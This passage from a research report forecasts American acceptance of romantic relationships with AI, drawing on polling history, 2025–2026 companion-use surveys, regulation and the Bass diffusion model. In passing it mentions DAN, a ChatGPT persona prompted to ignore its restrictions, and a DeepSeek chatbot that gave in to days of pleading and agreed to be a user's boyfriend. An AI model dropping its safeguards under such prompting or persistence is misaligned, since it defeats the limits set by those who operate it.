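Everyone aged 50 or over in 2021 was at least 20 in 1991, when approval was no higher than 64% in any age group. If none of them had changed their minds, about 64% at most would have approved in 2021. Instead, 91% did, so at least 27 points of that came from people changing their minds, apart from small effects of immigration and differences in lifespan.

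Generational replacement also contributed to the rise. Most people who were over 50 in 1991 had died by 2021, and nearly all adults under 50 in 2021 had come of age since 1991. People aged 50 and over make up a little under half of American adults. If their approval had stayed at 64%, national approval in 2021 would have been about 82% instead of 94%. By this estimate, people who were already adults in 1991 and changed their minds account for at least 12 of the 46 points gained since then. Replacement does not explain all of the other 34 points, because people who came of age after 1991 also changed their minds. Approval among those aged 18 to 29 in 2002 was 86%, and it had risen to about 97% by 2021, when they were in their late thirties and forties.

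Public opinion also changes slowly when it depends on younger people replacing older ones. Between 1994 and 1997, approval of interracial marriage jumped from 48% to 64%. About 2% of American adults in any year have just turned 18, so even if they had all approved and everyone who died had disapproved, three years of replacement would have added only about five points. Sampling error may explain a few more, but most of the jump must have come from people who changed their minds. If acceptance of AI relationships depends on sceptical older people dying, it would therefore take several decades.

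### Same-sex marriage

Gallup first asked about legal recognition of same-sex marriage in 1996, when 27% of Americans were in favour. Support reached 71% in 2022 and 2023, a rise of 44 points in 26 years. It has since slipped to 69% in 2024, 68% in 2025 and 65% in May 2026, according to Gallup's *U.S. Support for LGBTQ+ Issues Remains Down From Peak* (2026) and the previous year's poll. Each yearly fall is within the margin of error, but three in a row are harder to attribute to chance. In their Associated Press report on the poll, Mulvihill and Thomson-Deveaux (2026) said acceptance had flattened after more than two decades of growth.

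Most of the decline is among Republicans, whose support fell from 55% in 2022 to 37% in 2026, while Democrats stayed at 87%. Gallup (2025) called a 47-point gap between the parties the widest since the series began, and in 2026 the gap was 50 points. Support among independents may also be falling. It was 76% in 2025 and 67% in 2026, but figures for one party group in one poll are noisy. Gallup notes that conservative leaders were campaigning against diversity programmes over the same period. The timing is consistent with the campaign having reduced support, but a national trend cannot show that it did.

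Support for legal recognition of same-sex relationships has not moved together with moral approval of them. The share of Americans who called gay or lesbian relations morally acceptable rose from 40% in 2001 to 71% in 2022, the same as support for legal marriage. Moral acceptance fell first, dropping to 64% in 2023 while support for legal marriage stayed at 71%. Some people evidently favour a legal right to do something they consider wrong, so moral acceptance is the better guide to stigma.

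The 94% figure for interracial marriage dates from 2021, before most of this happened. Acceptance can reach a large majority and then decline, as it did for same-sex marriage in Gallup's polls. Extending the 1996 to 2022 trend would not have predicted that decline.

### In vitro fertilization

In vitro fertilization (IVF) is closer to AI relationships in one respect: it was a new technology when the public first judged it. Doctors fertilize an egg outside the body and then place the embryo in the uterus. Bailey's *From yuck to yippee* cites a 1969 Harris poll in which a majority of Americans believed that producing test-tube babies was "against God's will". The first such baby, Louise Brown, was born in England on 25 July 1978. Gallup interviewed 2,684 American adults by telephone on 4–7 August. Kiefer's *Gallup Brain* (2003) reports that 60% favoured the procedure, 28% opposed it, and 53%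 said they would use it themselves if they could not otherwise have a child.

Bailey takes the public response to IVF as a model of how people respond to new technology, with revulsion quickly giving way to approval. The Center for Genetics and Society argues that the public approved of IVF from the start, and that commentators who want people to get used to cloning and "designer babies" invented the turnaround.

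The two polls cannot settle the dispute because their questions were so different. Harris asked about God's will and a procedure that had not yet produced a child. Gallup asked people whether they opposed IVF because it was "not natural" or favoured it because it would let infertile couples have children, so the question itself included a sympathetic reason to support it. Some of the swing between 1969 and 1978 probably came from the wording, and no pollster seems to have asked the same question before and after the birth.

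Polls taken after 1978 show that support for IVF started high and rose modestly. *Community attitudes to assisted reproductive technology*, which draws on 14 Australian polls, puts support for IVF for infertile married couples at 77% in 1981 and 86% in 2001. In the United States, 82% of adults called IVF morally acceptable in 2024, according to Gallup's *Americans Back IVF; Divide on Morality of Destroying Embryos*. Only 49% said the same about destroying frozen embryos left over from the procedure.

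The public may have accepted IVF easily because its result, a baby, was so familiar. *'Now She's Just an Ordinary Baby'*, a study of British newspapers in 1978, describes how they covered the first IVF birth mainly as a story of one couple's happiness and paid less attention to the science. Most people already thought well of the babies that came from IVF and the couples who met through online dating, but an AI relationship has no such result.

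### Norms that stayed put

Every May since 2001, Gallup has read Americans a list of practices and asked whether each is morally acceptable or morally wrong. Gallup wrote most of the list before anyone knew which practices would gain acceptance, so it includes the practices that failed to gain it, which Cheok left out. The table gives the share of respondents who consider each practice morally acceptable. Most of the 2026 figures at the bottom of the list come from Catholic World Report's *Social acceptance of birth control, kids outside of marriage decreases in 2026* (2026).

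| Practice | First reading | Later reading | Latest reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marriage between Black and white people (approve) | 4% (1958) | 64% (1997) | 94% (2021) |
| Same-sex marriage (should be legal) | 27% (1996) | 71% (2022) | 65% (2026) |
| Gay or lesbian relations (morally acceptable) | 40% (2001) | 71% (2022) | 62% (2026) |
| Pornography (morally acceptable) | 30% (2011) | 43% (2018) | 31% (2026) |
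| Polygamy (morally acceptable) | 7% (2003) | 23% (2022–2024) | 19% (2026) |
| Cloning humans (morally acceptable) | 7% (2001) | 15% (2015) | 9% (2026) |
| Married people having an affair (morally acceptable) | 7% (2001) | 8% (2015) | 7% (2026) |

The list also gives a rough rate at which unpopular practices gain acceptance. Gallup (2003) asked about 16 practices, and fewer than half of Americans accepted eight of them. In 2026, a clear majority accepted only one of those eight, gay or lesbian relations. Opinion was almost evenly divided on abortion and doctor-assisted suicide, and majorities still condemned the other five. One in eight over 23 years is a much lower rate than Cheok's two examples suggest, though the list is short and several items, such as cloning animals, have nothing to do with intimacy.

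Disapproval of affairs is the most stable of these norms. Gallup's *Current Views on Premarital, Extramarital Sex* (2003) reported that 93% of Americans called them morally wrong. Surveys over the previous three decades, including those by the National Opinion Research Center, had found much the same. Over the following years, Americans became more accepting of premarital sex, divorce and homosexuality, but not of affairs.

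Human cloning is a useful check on forecasts based on IVF, because opponents called both unnatural. In 2015, when 15% of Americans accepted cloning humans, Gallup's *Once Taboo, Some Behaviors Now More Acceptable in U.S* listed it among the taboos that were easing. By 2025 acceptance was back to 8%. A forecaster relying on the history of IVF would have expected higher acceptance, although there has been no known birth of a cloned child to change people's minds, as Louise Brown's birth did for IVF.

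According to Gallup's *Understanding the Increase in Moral Acceptability of Polygamy* (2020), Americans' acceptance of polygamy fell to 5% in 2006 and then rose to 20% by 2020. Part of the rise, from 7% to 11%, came in 2011, when Gallup changed its definition of polygamy from one husband with several wives to a married person with more than one spouse. Acceptance kept rising under the new wording. Among young adults, it rose from 9% in 2003–2006 to 34% in 2018–2020. Gallup's Frank Newport thought the most likely cause was a general loosening of moral views, and also suggested that television series about polygamous families had made the arrangement seem more routine. Four in five Americans still do not accept polygamy, and acceptance has recently declined.

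The general loosening has stalled. Gallup's *Moral Acceptability Falls for Several Behaviors* reports that acceptance of five practices fell by six to nine points between 2025 and 2026. They include birth control, which had been the most widely accepted item on the list since 2012. The simultaneous drop in acceptance of practices as unrelated as birth control, gambling and cloning animals could reflect a change in public mood or an unusual 2026 sample.

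### Projecting the end of a prejudice

The psychologists Tessa Charlesworth and Mahzarin Banaji have published dated forecasts of when particular prejudices would disappear. Such forecasts are rare in this field. Their data come from Project Implicit, a website where volunteers test their own biases. Volunteers report their explicit attitudes on a scale from −3 to +3, where zero means no preference between, for example, gay and straight people. A reaction-time test measures their implicit attitudes. The score is above zero if a person sorts words and pictures faster when "straight" shares a key with "good" than when "gay" does.

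Charlesworth and Banaji (2022), in *Patterns of Implicit and Explicit Attitudes*, analysed 7.1 million tests taken in the United States from 2007 to 2020. Implicit anti-gay bias fell by 65% and explicit anti-gay bias by 75%, while implicit bias against old, disabled and fat people barely changed. The researchers then used ARIMA models, which project a series from its past trend, seasonal pattern and random shocks, to forecast when implicit anti-gay bias could reach neutrality if past trends continued. The central estimate was late 2027, with a 95% interval from mid-2022 to mid-2047.

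Charlesworth and colleagues added 2.5 million tests from 2021 to 2024. Under the model, implicit anti-gay bias would have fallen from 0.10 to 0.06 over that period, but it rose from 0.11 to 0.12. The new central estimate for when bias reaches neutrality is late 2039, twelve years later than the previous estimate, with an interval from 2029 to 2076.

Some of the reversals sound larger in percentages than they are. Explicit bias against Black people rose by 79%, but only from −0.04 to −0.01, which is still almost exactly no preference. Conservatives' explicit anti-gay bias did rise substantially, from 0.82 to 1.11. Liberals moved slightly further in the opposite direction, which matches the party split in Gallup's polls.

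The reversal also complicates forecasts based on cohort replacement. Bias fell fastest among young respondents before 2021 and rose fastest among them afterwards. Their implicit anti-gay score went from 0.02 to 0.07, still far below the 0.27 of older respondents. Younger generations therefore still lower the average as they replace older ones, but by less than before. Project Implicit's respondents are not a random sample, and about three quarters took the test because a school or employer assigned it. The researchers reweighted each year's sample to the same mix of age, sex, race, education and politics, which corrects for changes in those traits but not for other changes in who visits the site.

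The researchers compared the models' errors with those of a naive forecast, which assumes no change from the last observed value. The naive forecast did better in nine of the twelve series for 2017–2020, when several biases fell faster than predicted, and in six of the twelve for 2021–2024. The models' wide intervals were more reliable. For implicit anti-gay bias, 96% of the monthly scores after 2020 fell inside the 95% interval. Charlesworth and Banaji also cite a 1994 review of more than 100 opinions in the General Social Survey, in which about three quarters of the trends were flat or moved at a slow, predictable pace. "No change" is therefore a sensible starting forecast for most attitudes over a few years.

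### What the civil-rights comparison leaves out

Bans on interracial and same-sex marriage wronged both partners, who wanted to marry, could say so, and were denied something their own society allowed to others. The movements against these bans asked people to recognize the equal dignity of everyone involved, and that argument won over much of the public. In a relationship between a person and an AI, only the person is known to have rights that a law could violate. The argument therefore applies only to the person, unless AI systems turn out to have interests of their own and the capacity to consent.

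This difference matters to the forecast as well as to the moral question. Most non-white Americans already approved of interracial marriage in 1968, so the cause began with millions of supporters who had a personal stake in it. Many parents, colleagues and friends of gay people had a reason to reconsider their views when someone they knew came out. Charlesworth and colleagues note that legal change coincided with grassroots campaigns and more gay and lesbian people in the media, and they doubt that a weaker signal would have shifted attitudes as much. People in AI relationships can campaign for themselves, as Kondo did for fictosexuals, though his association had only four members.

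Defenders of the comparison can reply that a forecast predicts how people will react, not whether they are right. Survey respondents may feel the same discomfort at any unfamiliar kind of couple, and the discomfort may fade with exposure whether or not anyone's rights are at stake. The polls give this some support. IVF won acceptance although opponents called it unnatural, and acceptance of polygamy grew without any victory in court. Newport, in Gallup's *Trends in U.S. Adults' Acceptance of Moral and Values Behaviors*, attributes more permissive views on divorce and unmarried sex to a growing belief that such matters are a personal choice. Someone who talks to a chatbot at home could benefit from that belief even if no one decides what the chatbot is owed.

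Familiarity does not always bring acceptance. Affairs are about as familiar as any conduct on Gallup's list, yet the public still condemns them, presumably because they betray someone. How people judge AI relationships may therefore depend on how they classify them. If they see a married person's chatbot romance as an affair, they will apply one of the most stable norms Gallup has measured. If they see a single person's chatbot romance as a private choice, they will apply a norm that loosened for about twenty years and has only recently begun to tighten.

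## Use and stigma of AI relationships in 2025 and 2026

At the end of 2026, probably 1% to 3% of American adults are in an AI relationship. Most of the others say they would not want one, and no pollster appears to have asked a national sample whether such relationships are acceptable for other people. The 1% to 3% figure is an estimate because surveys about AI companions and partners have produced numbers from under 1% to more than a third. The results vary mostly because pollsters counted different things and asked different groups of people.

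### How many people have one

The most reliable American figures come from a Pew Research Center survey in February 2026. Pew's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026) gives the results for all adults, and its *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026) breaks them down by age. Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center used a much broader definition in May for *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026). Verasight's *Almost no one has bonded emotionally with an AI chatbot* (2025) covers feelings rather than use.

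Two organisations that promote marriage have studied romantic use of AI. The Institute for Family Studies asked single people about AI partners in late 2024 for *Artificial Intelligence and Relationships*. *Secret Soulmates* (Willoughby, Carroll and colleagues, 2026), which it later published with the Wheatley Institute at Brigham Young University, reports a survey of young adults who already had a human partner. Two international surveys cover young people. *Global study finds a third of young people have an AI companion* (Crossmap News, 2026) describes one by Young Life, a Christian youth organisation, and *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) describes one by Gallup.

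| Source | Date | Sample | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Institute for Family Studies | Late 2024 | Single US adults under 40 | Has an AI romantic partner | Under 1% |
| Verasight | Nov 2025 | 1,000 US adults | Has ever felt an emotional or romantic connection with a chatbot | 6% |
| Pew Research Center | Feb 2026 | US adults | Uses chatbots for companionship | 4% |
| Pew Research Center | Feb 2026 | US adults | Uses chatbots for emotional support or advice | 10% |
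| Imagining the Digital Future Center | May 2026 | US adults who use the internet | Any of seven uses in the past six months, including entertainment | 27% |
| Willoughby and colleagues | Published 2026 | 2,431 partnered Americans aged 18–30 | Often chats with an AI that acts like a committed partner | 15% |
| Crossmap News | Sept 2026 | Adolescents and young adults in 11 countries | Has an AI companion | Over a third |
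| Gault | Nov 2026 | Over 16,000 people aged 15–22 in 16 countries | Has used AI as a companion | 33% |

Nearly all of the gap between Elon's 27% and Pew's 4% comes from the difference in definitions. Elon counted anyone who had used a chatbot for at least one of seven purposes, and two thirds of the people it counted had used one to entertain themselves. Only 20% of them had turned to a chatbot when they felt lonely, and 9% had used one for romantic chat, which is about 5% and 2.4% of all adult internet users. The 5% is close to Pew's 4% for companionship.

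The 2.4% is the best starting point for a forecast, though it only roughly measures how many people have AI relationships. It includes people who tried a flirtatious role-play once, and it misses anyone too embarrassed to admit to a relationship. Rainie and Husser (2026), who ran the survey, had the polling firm YouGov screen about 4,000 adults to find 1,000 who met the definition. The 9% therefore represents only about 90 people, so the 2.4% also has a wide margin of error.

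The 15% from Willoughby and colleagues is harder to reconcile with Pew's survey, in which 7% of all adults under 30 used chatbots for companionship of any kind, including friendship. Among the partnered young adults in *Secret Soulmates*, 15% often chatted with a romantic AI and another 34% had tried it, though the report's summary puts the second figure at 20% to 30%. *Secret Soulmates* defines such systems as ones that simulate "romantic, sexual, or emotional relationships", so some respondents may have had friendly conversations in mind.

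The sample was also unusual. Qualtrics, which ran the survey, drew respondents from online panels and set quotas for sex, region and race. Even so, 15% of the final sample described themselves as completely or mostly homosexual and another 17% as bisexual, far more than most surveys of young Americans find. Paid online panels also attract some people who click through without reading. The researchers removed those who failed attention checks, but even a few who pass can badly inflate the count of a rare behaviour. Willoughby and colleagues acknowledge that the exact rate is hard to determine, and cite a Gallup survey of 2,500 people aged 18 to 28 in which 10% had used a chatbot as a girlfriend or boyfriend in the past month.

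The under-1% figure from late 2024 and the 15% figure come from different questions, so the gap between them is not evidence of rapid growth. People can chat with an AI that acts like a partner without saying they have a partner.

The same people can give different answers when the question changes. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025), an earlier study with the same title as the Elon report, surveyed users of Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters. Just under 12% named companionship as their main reason for using it, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds*. But 51% used words such as "friend", "companion" or "romantic partner" when they described the chatbot in their own words, and 11.8% used romantic terms. A question about purpose, like Pew's, may therefore miss people who started using a chatbot for another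 reason and grew attached to it.

Both international surveys found that about a third of young people had an AI companion, but "companion" is a loosely defined term. In the Gallup survey, young people in most countries were more likely to rate their AI companionship as medium than as high or low. The result also can't be assumed to hold in the United States, because young Americans, Canadians and Britons reported the least interest in AI. 20% of them used it daily, compared with almost 40% in Brazil.

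A widely quoted figure for American teenagers has another problem because it also counts students who only know someone who has had an AI relationship. *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (Chen and Hiniker, 2026) cites a 2025 survey by the Center for Democracy and Technology in which about one in five high school students said that they or someone they knew had had a romantic relationship with an AI. If each student knew about the love lives of 30 others, one in five would say yes even if only 0.7% of students had ever had such a relationship (1 − 0.993³¹ ≈ 0.2). Another circulating figure, the 28% in Vantage Point Dallas Counseling's *Artificial Romance*, comes from a therapy practice and is several times higher than any figure consistent with Pew's or Elon's results.

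None of these surveys provides a trend. Chatbot use in general has clearly grown. About half of American adults now use chatbots, and a quarter use them daily, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI* (2026). But Pew changed the wording of that question in 2026, as it had done with online dating, so even this series has a break.

### Willingness and acceptance

Verasight's *Few Americans would consider AI as a romantic partner* (2026) reports that 92% of 1,000 adults were unlikely to consider an AI romantic partner, including 88% who were "not likely at all" to. This measures willingness, which can be very low even when acceptance is high. For example, few heterosexual Americans would consider marrying someone of their own sex, but most think other people should be able to.

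The Institute for Family Studies came a little closer to measuring disapproval. Among single adults under 40, 7% were open to an AI romantic partner, 22% had mixed feelings or were unsure, and 71% were uncomfortable with the idea or against it. That last group combines people who would dislike having an AI partner with people who think it is wrong, so disapproval could be much lower than 71%.

*Secret Soulmates* comes closest to measuring acceptance. Of the partnered young adults surveyed, 37% agreed that using a romantic AI companion while married was acceptable, 32% were neutral, and fewer than a third disagreed. When asked whether it was cheating, about 40% said no, 28% were neutral, and about a third said yes. Only 7% of Americans call affairs morally acceptable, so most of these respondents evidently did not see an AI romance as an ordinary affair. The public as a whole is probably less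 lenient, because about half of this sample had tried such a chatbot and nobody in it was over 30. But a married user is the hardest case to accept, and the survey had no question about single users.

Talker Research's *1 in 10 Americans have had a flirty conversation with AI*, a commercial poll, found that 24% of Americans count flirting with an AI as cheating. Among Generation Z, the youngest adults, 36% called romance with an AI a relationship dealbreaker. Most respondents in Match Group's survey of singles also saw AI companion apps as a red flag. These answers are about whom people would date, and someone can rule out a partner who has an AI girlfriend and still think a neighbour's is the neighbour's own business.

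No pollster appears to have repeated a question about AI relationships in the same words, so it is not yet known whether acceptance is rising or falling. Verasight ran two surveys six months apart, but one asked about past feelings and the other about a possible future partner. Asking a strict acceptance question now would give forecasters a baseline from the practice's first decade, which they lack for online dating.

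### Young adults are not more favourable

In Pew's February survey, adults under 30 were seven times as likely as those aged 65 and over to use chatbots for companionship. But Pew Research Center's *Do Americans think chatbots help or hurt people using them for loneliness* (2026), a survey of 3,488 adults in June, found that adults under 30 were also the most likely to say that chatbots do more harm than good. These results don't support forecasting that acceptance will rise as younger cohorts replace older ones.

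| Age | Hurt more | Help more | Not sure | "Hurt" as a share of those who chose hurt or help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 49% | 23% | 15% | 68% |
| 30–49 | 40% | 23% | 25% | 63% |
| 50–64 | 36% | 19% | 29% | 65% |
| 65 and over | 32% | 11% | 40% | 74% |

The last column, calculated from Pew's figures, shows that the age groups differ little among people who chose a side, and that the oldest are the most negative. Young adults are more negative overall mainly because fewer of them are unsure. The survey is therefore not evidence that young adults are especially hostile. But the generation most familiar with chatbots has not become any fonder of this use of them, which is a problem for a forecast based on cohort replacement.

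Two other American surveys also found more disapproval among younger adults. In late 2024, 74% of single Generation Z adults were uncomfortable with or opposed to having an AI romantic partner, compared with 67% of Millennials. Talker Research found that younger Americans were more likely to say that flirting with an AI is cheating.

In the YouGov survey of six economies, reported by Agence France-Presse, young adults were instead the most optimistic about AI companions. The questions may explain part of the conflict. YouGov asked about the next decade, which invites people to imagine better technology, while Pew asked how chatbots now affect people who use them for loneliness. A 22-year-old could reasonably think that current companions are bad for people and that future ones will be good for them. Young Americans may also be less optimistic than young adults elsewhere, since the six-economy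 averages include Indonesia, where opinion is much more favourable.

None of these questions strictly measures acceptance, since people can believe that chatbots harm lonely people without looking down on anyone who uses them. But the belief that online dating worked was associated with respect for the people who did it, and the belief that chatbots make lonely people worse off seems unlikely to help the reputation of chatbot users.

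### Secrecy and shame

In the spring and summer of 2026, Chen and Hiniker interviewed 16 people who had formed romantic relationships with AI companions when they were 18 to 25. They recruited through online communities and by contacting people who had spoken publicly about their relationships. Shame came up repeatedly. One man said the worst part was that "you can't tell anyone", because people would call him crazy. A 21-year-old woman watched videos mocking people who turned to AI for emotional support and read comments saying they did so because no one loved them. She began to doubt whether what she was doing was all right.

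The same pattern appears among older users. In *Large Language Lovers* (2026), one participant told their adult children about using AI for business but not about the romance. Participants differed in how much they told family, friends and coworkers. As public interest in AI relationships grew, they tended to prefer private or invite-only forums, where they felt less exposed to trolling.

One case in Chen and Hiniker's study suggests that some of the stigma around AI relationships comes from opposition to AI in general. A 20-year-old man hid his AI boyfriends from his artist friends, who were strongly against AI of any kind, while his family encouraged him to talk to the boyfriends when he was having an autistic meltdown. Online dating faced less of this problem, because most people who disliked dating sites had nothing against the internet. Pew found in 2026 that more American adults expected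 AI to affect them negatively than positively. Attitudes to AI relationships may therefore worsen for reasons unrelated to romance, such as fear of losing a job.

Interview studies can't show how common shame is, since researchers find participants in communities that may attract people who feel judged elsewhere. *Secret Soulmates* measures secrecy from a partner rather than shame. Among regular users, 30% said their human partner knew nothing about their use, 11% said the partner was somewhat aware and 14% mostly aware. The remaining 45% or so had told their partner everything. Of those hiding their use, 69% thought it somewhat or extremely important that the partner not find out the full extent.

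Hiding an AI companion from a spouse is weaker evidence of stigma than hiding one from friends, because people also conceal things from a spouse to avoid hurting them. About half of regular users expected their partner to react well if they found out, while 52% of those who had not fully disclosed their use expected disapproval. The users who most feared their partner's reaction had probably kept quiet. About 42% of frequent users also said secrecy took little or no effort, since partners rarely check a chatbot's history.

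*My Boyfriend is AI* (2025), an analysis of 1,506 posts on the Reddit forum r/MyBoyfriendIsAI, seems to show the opposite. In 4.1% of posts (about 62), the poster had a human partner who knew about the AI companion, while in only 0.7% (about 11) the poster kept it secret from their partner. Most posts came from people who were single or did not mention a human partner. But the forum probably undercounts secret relationships, because people hiding one have good reason not to write about it publicly.

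*Can’t help falling in love… with a bot?* analysed YouTube comments, some of which called users of AI companions delusional or creepy. The study treats these labels as stigma that marks certain people's love as illegitimate. Other commenters replied that human relationships are often dishonest and transactional too, and questioned why they should be the standard. People who comment on videos are not a representative sample of the public, so the study does not measure how widespread the contempt is.

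Some users respond to the contempt publicly. Sara Megan Kay found Replika in 2021 and started "My Husband, the Replika" the following year. "We're lonely, not stupid," she told Axios for *AI companions are filling the human connection gaps* (2026). Kay does not think most people would choose AI over human connection. The charge of loneliness, which she concedes, resembles the old belief that online daters were desperate, and an AI relationship, unlike a marriage, does little to disprove it.

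Experiments could separate these judgments by giving people the same description of a person and changing only the partner, as Scherer and Iannone did for parasocial relationships. Such experiments on AI partners are hard to find. The nearest are six studies with 3,935 British participants by Claessens, Veitch and Everett (2025), in *Negative perceptions of outsourcing to artificial intelligence*. Participants thought worse of people who handed tasks to AI, including social ones such as writing wedding vows, partly because people who make less effort seem less sincere. People may judge someone who appears to have chosen an easy partner over a difficult one in the same way. But wedding vows are meant for a spouse, who can reasonably expect effort, whereas a single person with an AI partner is not depriving anyone of it.

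New devices could make AI relationships harder to hide. Participants in *If I Can See You* (2026) considered AI companions with a visible body, which other people might notice. One said that friends "already freaked out on the voice". Another disliked telling people about talking to AIs and worried that a visible companion would suggest they couldn't deal with humans. A companion that appears beside its user in a café would be less private than a text-based AI relationship, which is as private as online dating was.

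### Differences between countries

When YouGov asked whether AI companions would improve connection and sexual wellness, 50% agreed in Indonesia, 34% in Hong Kong, 24% in Japan, 20% in the United States, 15% in Germany and 9% in Britain. YouGov described its results as a split between Western and Asian markets, but Japan is much closer to the United States than to Indonesia. Japanese companies have sold romance with fictional characters for more than thirty years, yet this long familiarity evidently did not make the Japanese public much more optimistic than the American one.

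Few respondents anywhere wanted an "AI intimacy doll", the most physical version. Across all 9,912 respondents, 17% would consider one and 59% would not. A Tokyo media company commissioned the survey. Its broad category of "AI intimacy companions" ranged from chatbots to sex dolls, so someone who approved of chatbots might well have been repelled by the dolls.

Gallup's survey of young people gives a different ranking. Almost half of Australians with AI companions rated the relationship as high quality, compared with 12% in Poland. That gap between two Western countries is wider than some of YouGov's gaps between Asian and Western ones. Within the United States, Asian adults were the only group in Pew's June survey more likely to say that chatbots help lonely people (37%) than hurt them (25%). Among white adults, 16% said they help and 43% said they hurt. Pew interviewed Asian adults only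 in English, so the result may not hold for recent immigrants.

China has a large and visible community of people with AI partners but no comparable polling. In March 2024 a woman known as Lisa began posting on the social platform Xiaohongshu about her relationship with DAN, a version of ChatGPT that users prompt to ignore its restrictions. Wang, Pang and Hui (2025) report in *'My Dataset of Love'* that she gained more than 933,000 followers, and that her mother thanked DAN for looking after her daughter. The study's summary says that users grew more positive "without social stigma", but this refers to how freely they could confide in the AI, not to whether the Chinese public accepts them. Many of Lisa's followers may also follow her out of curiosity rather than approval.

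### Laws, harms and company rules

Much of the publicity about AI companions has concerned deaths. A Belgian man killed himself in 2023 after six weeks of growing dependence on a chatbot, and in 2024 the family of Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, sued Character.AI after his suicide. Pang, Wang and colleagues (2026) mention both cases in *The AI Amplifier Effect*, a study based on interviews with 30 people from a Chinese-language community. They argue that a chatbot intensifies its user's existing emotional state, which would explain why some users recover from loneliness and others get worse.

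Crimes by people who met their victims online also made news, but Americans came to respect online daters even as they continued to worry about safety. Stories of harm from AI may hurt users' reputations more, because the danger comes from the attachment itself. A woman attacked by a man from a dating site is seen as someone else's victim, while a user who becomes dependent on a chatbot fits an existing stereotype of people who can't tell fiction from reality. In the blog post *The Satanic Panic Found a Chat Window*, llwyrnsloop accepts that the danger is real but argues that moral panics usually focus on the wrong part of a problem. If that is right, the alarm could fade as earlier ones did.

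American states have so far regulated companion chatbots as products with risks. California's Senate Bill 243, in force since January 2026, requires operators to tell users they are talking to an AI if users might otherwise be misled, and to have a procedure for responding to users who mention suicide. At least every three hours, operators must also remind users they know to be minors to take a break. New York's law, in force since November 2025, requires operators to remind all users regularly that the companion is not human. China's internet regulator proposed rules for humanlike chatbots in December 2025, including a reminder after two hours of continuous use.

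None of these measures bans adults from having AI relationships. Safety rules could make the practice more respectable if people believe the state has made it tolerably safe, or they could confirm the belief that it is dangerous. Users often dislike the reminders that their companion is an AI. One of Chen and Hiniker's participants said it felt really bad to get one in the middle of a conversation.

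Other proposals express disapproval more directly. Ohio's House Bill 469, introduced in 2025, would declare AI systems nonsentient and bar them from marrying people. No American state recognizes such marriages, so the bill would change little in practice, but it would make the state's position official before many people had asked for recognition.

Existing age limits have had little effect on the youngest users. The most popular chatbots require users to be at least 13, yet nearly half of American 9- to 12-year-olds have used a chatbot or AI companion, according to the Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026). Character.AI has removed open-ended chat for users under 18, and US senators have proposed banning AI companions for all minors. Stricter limits, if they worked, would probably slow the spread of use, because people would first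 encounter AI romance at 18 instead of 13. But they might also help acceptance, because many of the worst stories are about children, and adults who want to be left alone have a stronger case if the practice is clearly confined to adults.

Companies' rules matter at least as much as laws because they determine what a companion will do. After a safety update to Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, one of Chen and Hiniker's participants argued with a companion that had begun to refuse intimate conversation. Another spent three or four days declaring her love to a DeepSeek chatbot, which kept telling her to love someone in the real world, until it finally agreed to be her boyfriend. Such refusals seem to deter some attachments and only delay others. Most participants blamed the company or the regulators for these changes, not the companion.

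General chatbots also make AI relationships easier to start than dedicated apps do. ChatGPT was the most common platform among the romantic users in *Secret Soulmates*, and 83% of Elon's companion users had used it in the past six months. Users don't have to download an embarrassing app that a spouse might notice. As long as general chatbots allow romance, AI relationships can become more common even if their reputation doesn't improve.

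Companies can also take an AI partner away. Pang and colleagues recount that Replika removed erotic role-play in 2023 and restored it for existing users after a backlash, and that many users called for the return of GPT-4o after OpenAI withdrew it. One of their interviewees described a period of trembling at the thought of losing a partner to "the edicts of the platform". A couple who married after meeting on Match.com would still be married if the site closed. Relatives who are asked to take an AI relationship seriously can point out that it depends on a company continuing to supply one of the partners.

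## Models of adoption and attitude change

Surveys from 2026 suggest that about 2% of American adults use AI for romance, and no repeated survey question yet shows a trend. Forecasting from that starting level requires a diffusion model, which is an equation or simulation of how a practice spreads through a population. Marketing researchers developed the best-known models to predict sales of refrigerators and televisions, while social scientists developed others to explain riots and revolutions. Online dating has been surveyed for long enough to test some of these models.

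### The Bass model

In *A New Product Growth for Model Consumer Durables* (1969), the marketing scholar Frank Bass assumed that two forces lead people to buy something new. One is outside influence, such as advertising and news coverage, and the other is contact with people who already have it. The model covers only those who will adopt eventually, whose number is the ceiling, m. If F(t) is the share of them who have adopted by time t, then the rate at which the remaining people adopt, called the hazard, is

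hazard = p + qF(t)

Here p measures outside influence and q measures the influence of earlier adopters. With p = 0.03 and q = 0.38, people who have not yet adopted do so at a rate of 3% a year at launch and 22% a year once half of the eventual adopters have adopted.

Multiplying the hazard by the share who remain gives the rate of new adoption, (p + qF)(1 − F). Starting from zero adopters, the solution is

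F(t) = (1 − e^(−(p+q)t)) / (1 + (q/p)e^(−(p+q)t))

New adoption is fastest when F reaches ½ − p/(2q), a little under half. Mahajan, Muller and Srivastava (1990), in *Determination of Adopter Categories by Using Innovation Diffusion Models*, give the time at which this happens:

peak time = ln(q/p) / (p + q)

If q is smaller than p, adoption is fastest at launch and slows from then on. Lilien, Rangaswamy and De Bruyn give blockbuster films as an example in *The Bass Model*.

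Sultan, Farley and Lehmann (1990), in *A Meta-analysis of Applications of Diffusion Models*, pooled 213 applications from 15 articles. Forecasters usually quote its averages of p = 0.03 for outside influence and q = 0.38 for contact with earlier adopters. With these values in the Bass model, new adoptions peak at ln(q/p)/(p + q) = 6.2 years, when 46% of eventual adopters have joined. A third adopt within five years, 81% within ten and 97% within fifteen. About 21% of all adoptions come from outside influence and the rest from contact with earlier adopters.

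When p is zero, the Bass curve becomes the logistic curve, a symmetrical S shape. It needs a few initial adopters, because nobody adopts without contact with an adopter. Its log-odds, ln(F/(1 − F)), rise by the same amount every year, so a forecaster can fit the curve to two data points by drawing a straight line through their log-odds.

Fitting an S-shaped curve to adoption data does not prove that people are copying each other, because the same shape can appear if people differ in how inclined they are to adopt or in when they can afford to.

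### Adopter categories

The sociologist Everett Rogers had already sorted adopters into five groups, from innovators to laggards. He assumed that adoption dates follow a bell curve and divided it at fixed distances from the average date. Mahajan and colleagues noticed that two of his dividing lines, one standard deviation either side of the average, are the points where a bell curve switches the direction in which it bends. They divided the Bass curve at its equivalent points, which vary by product.

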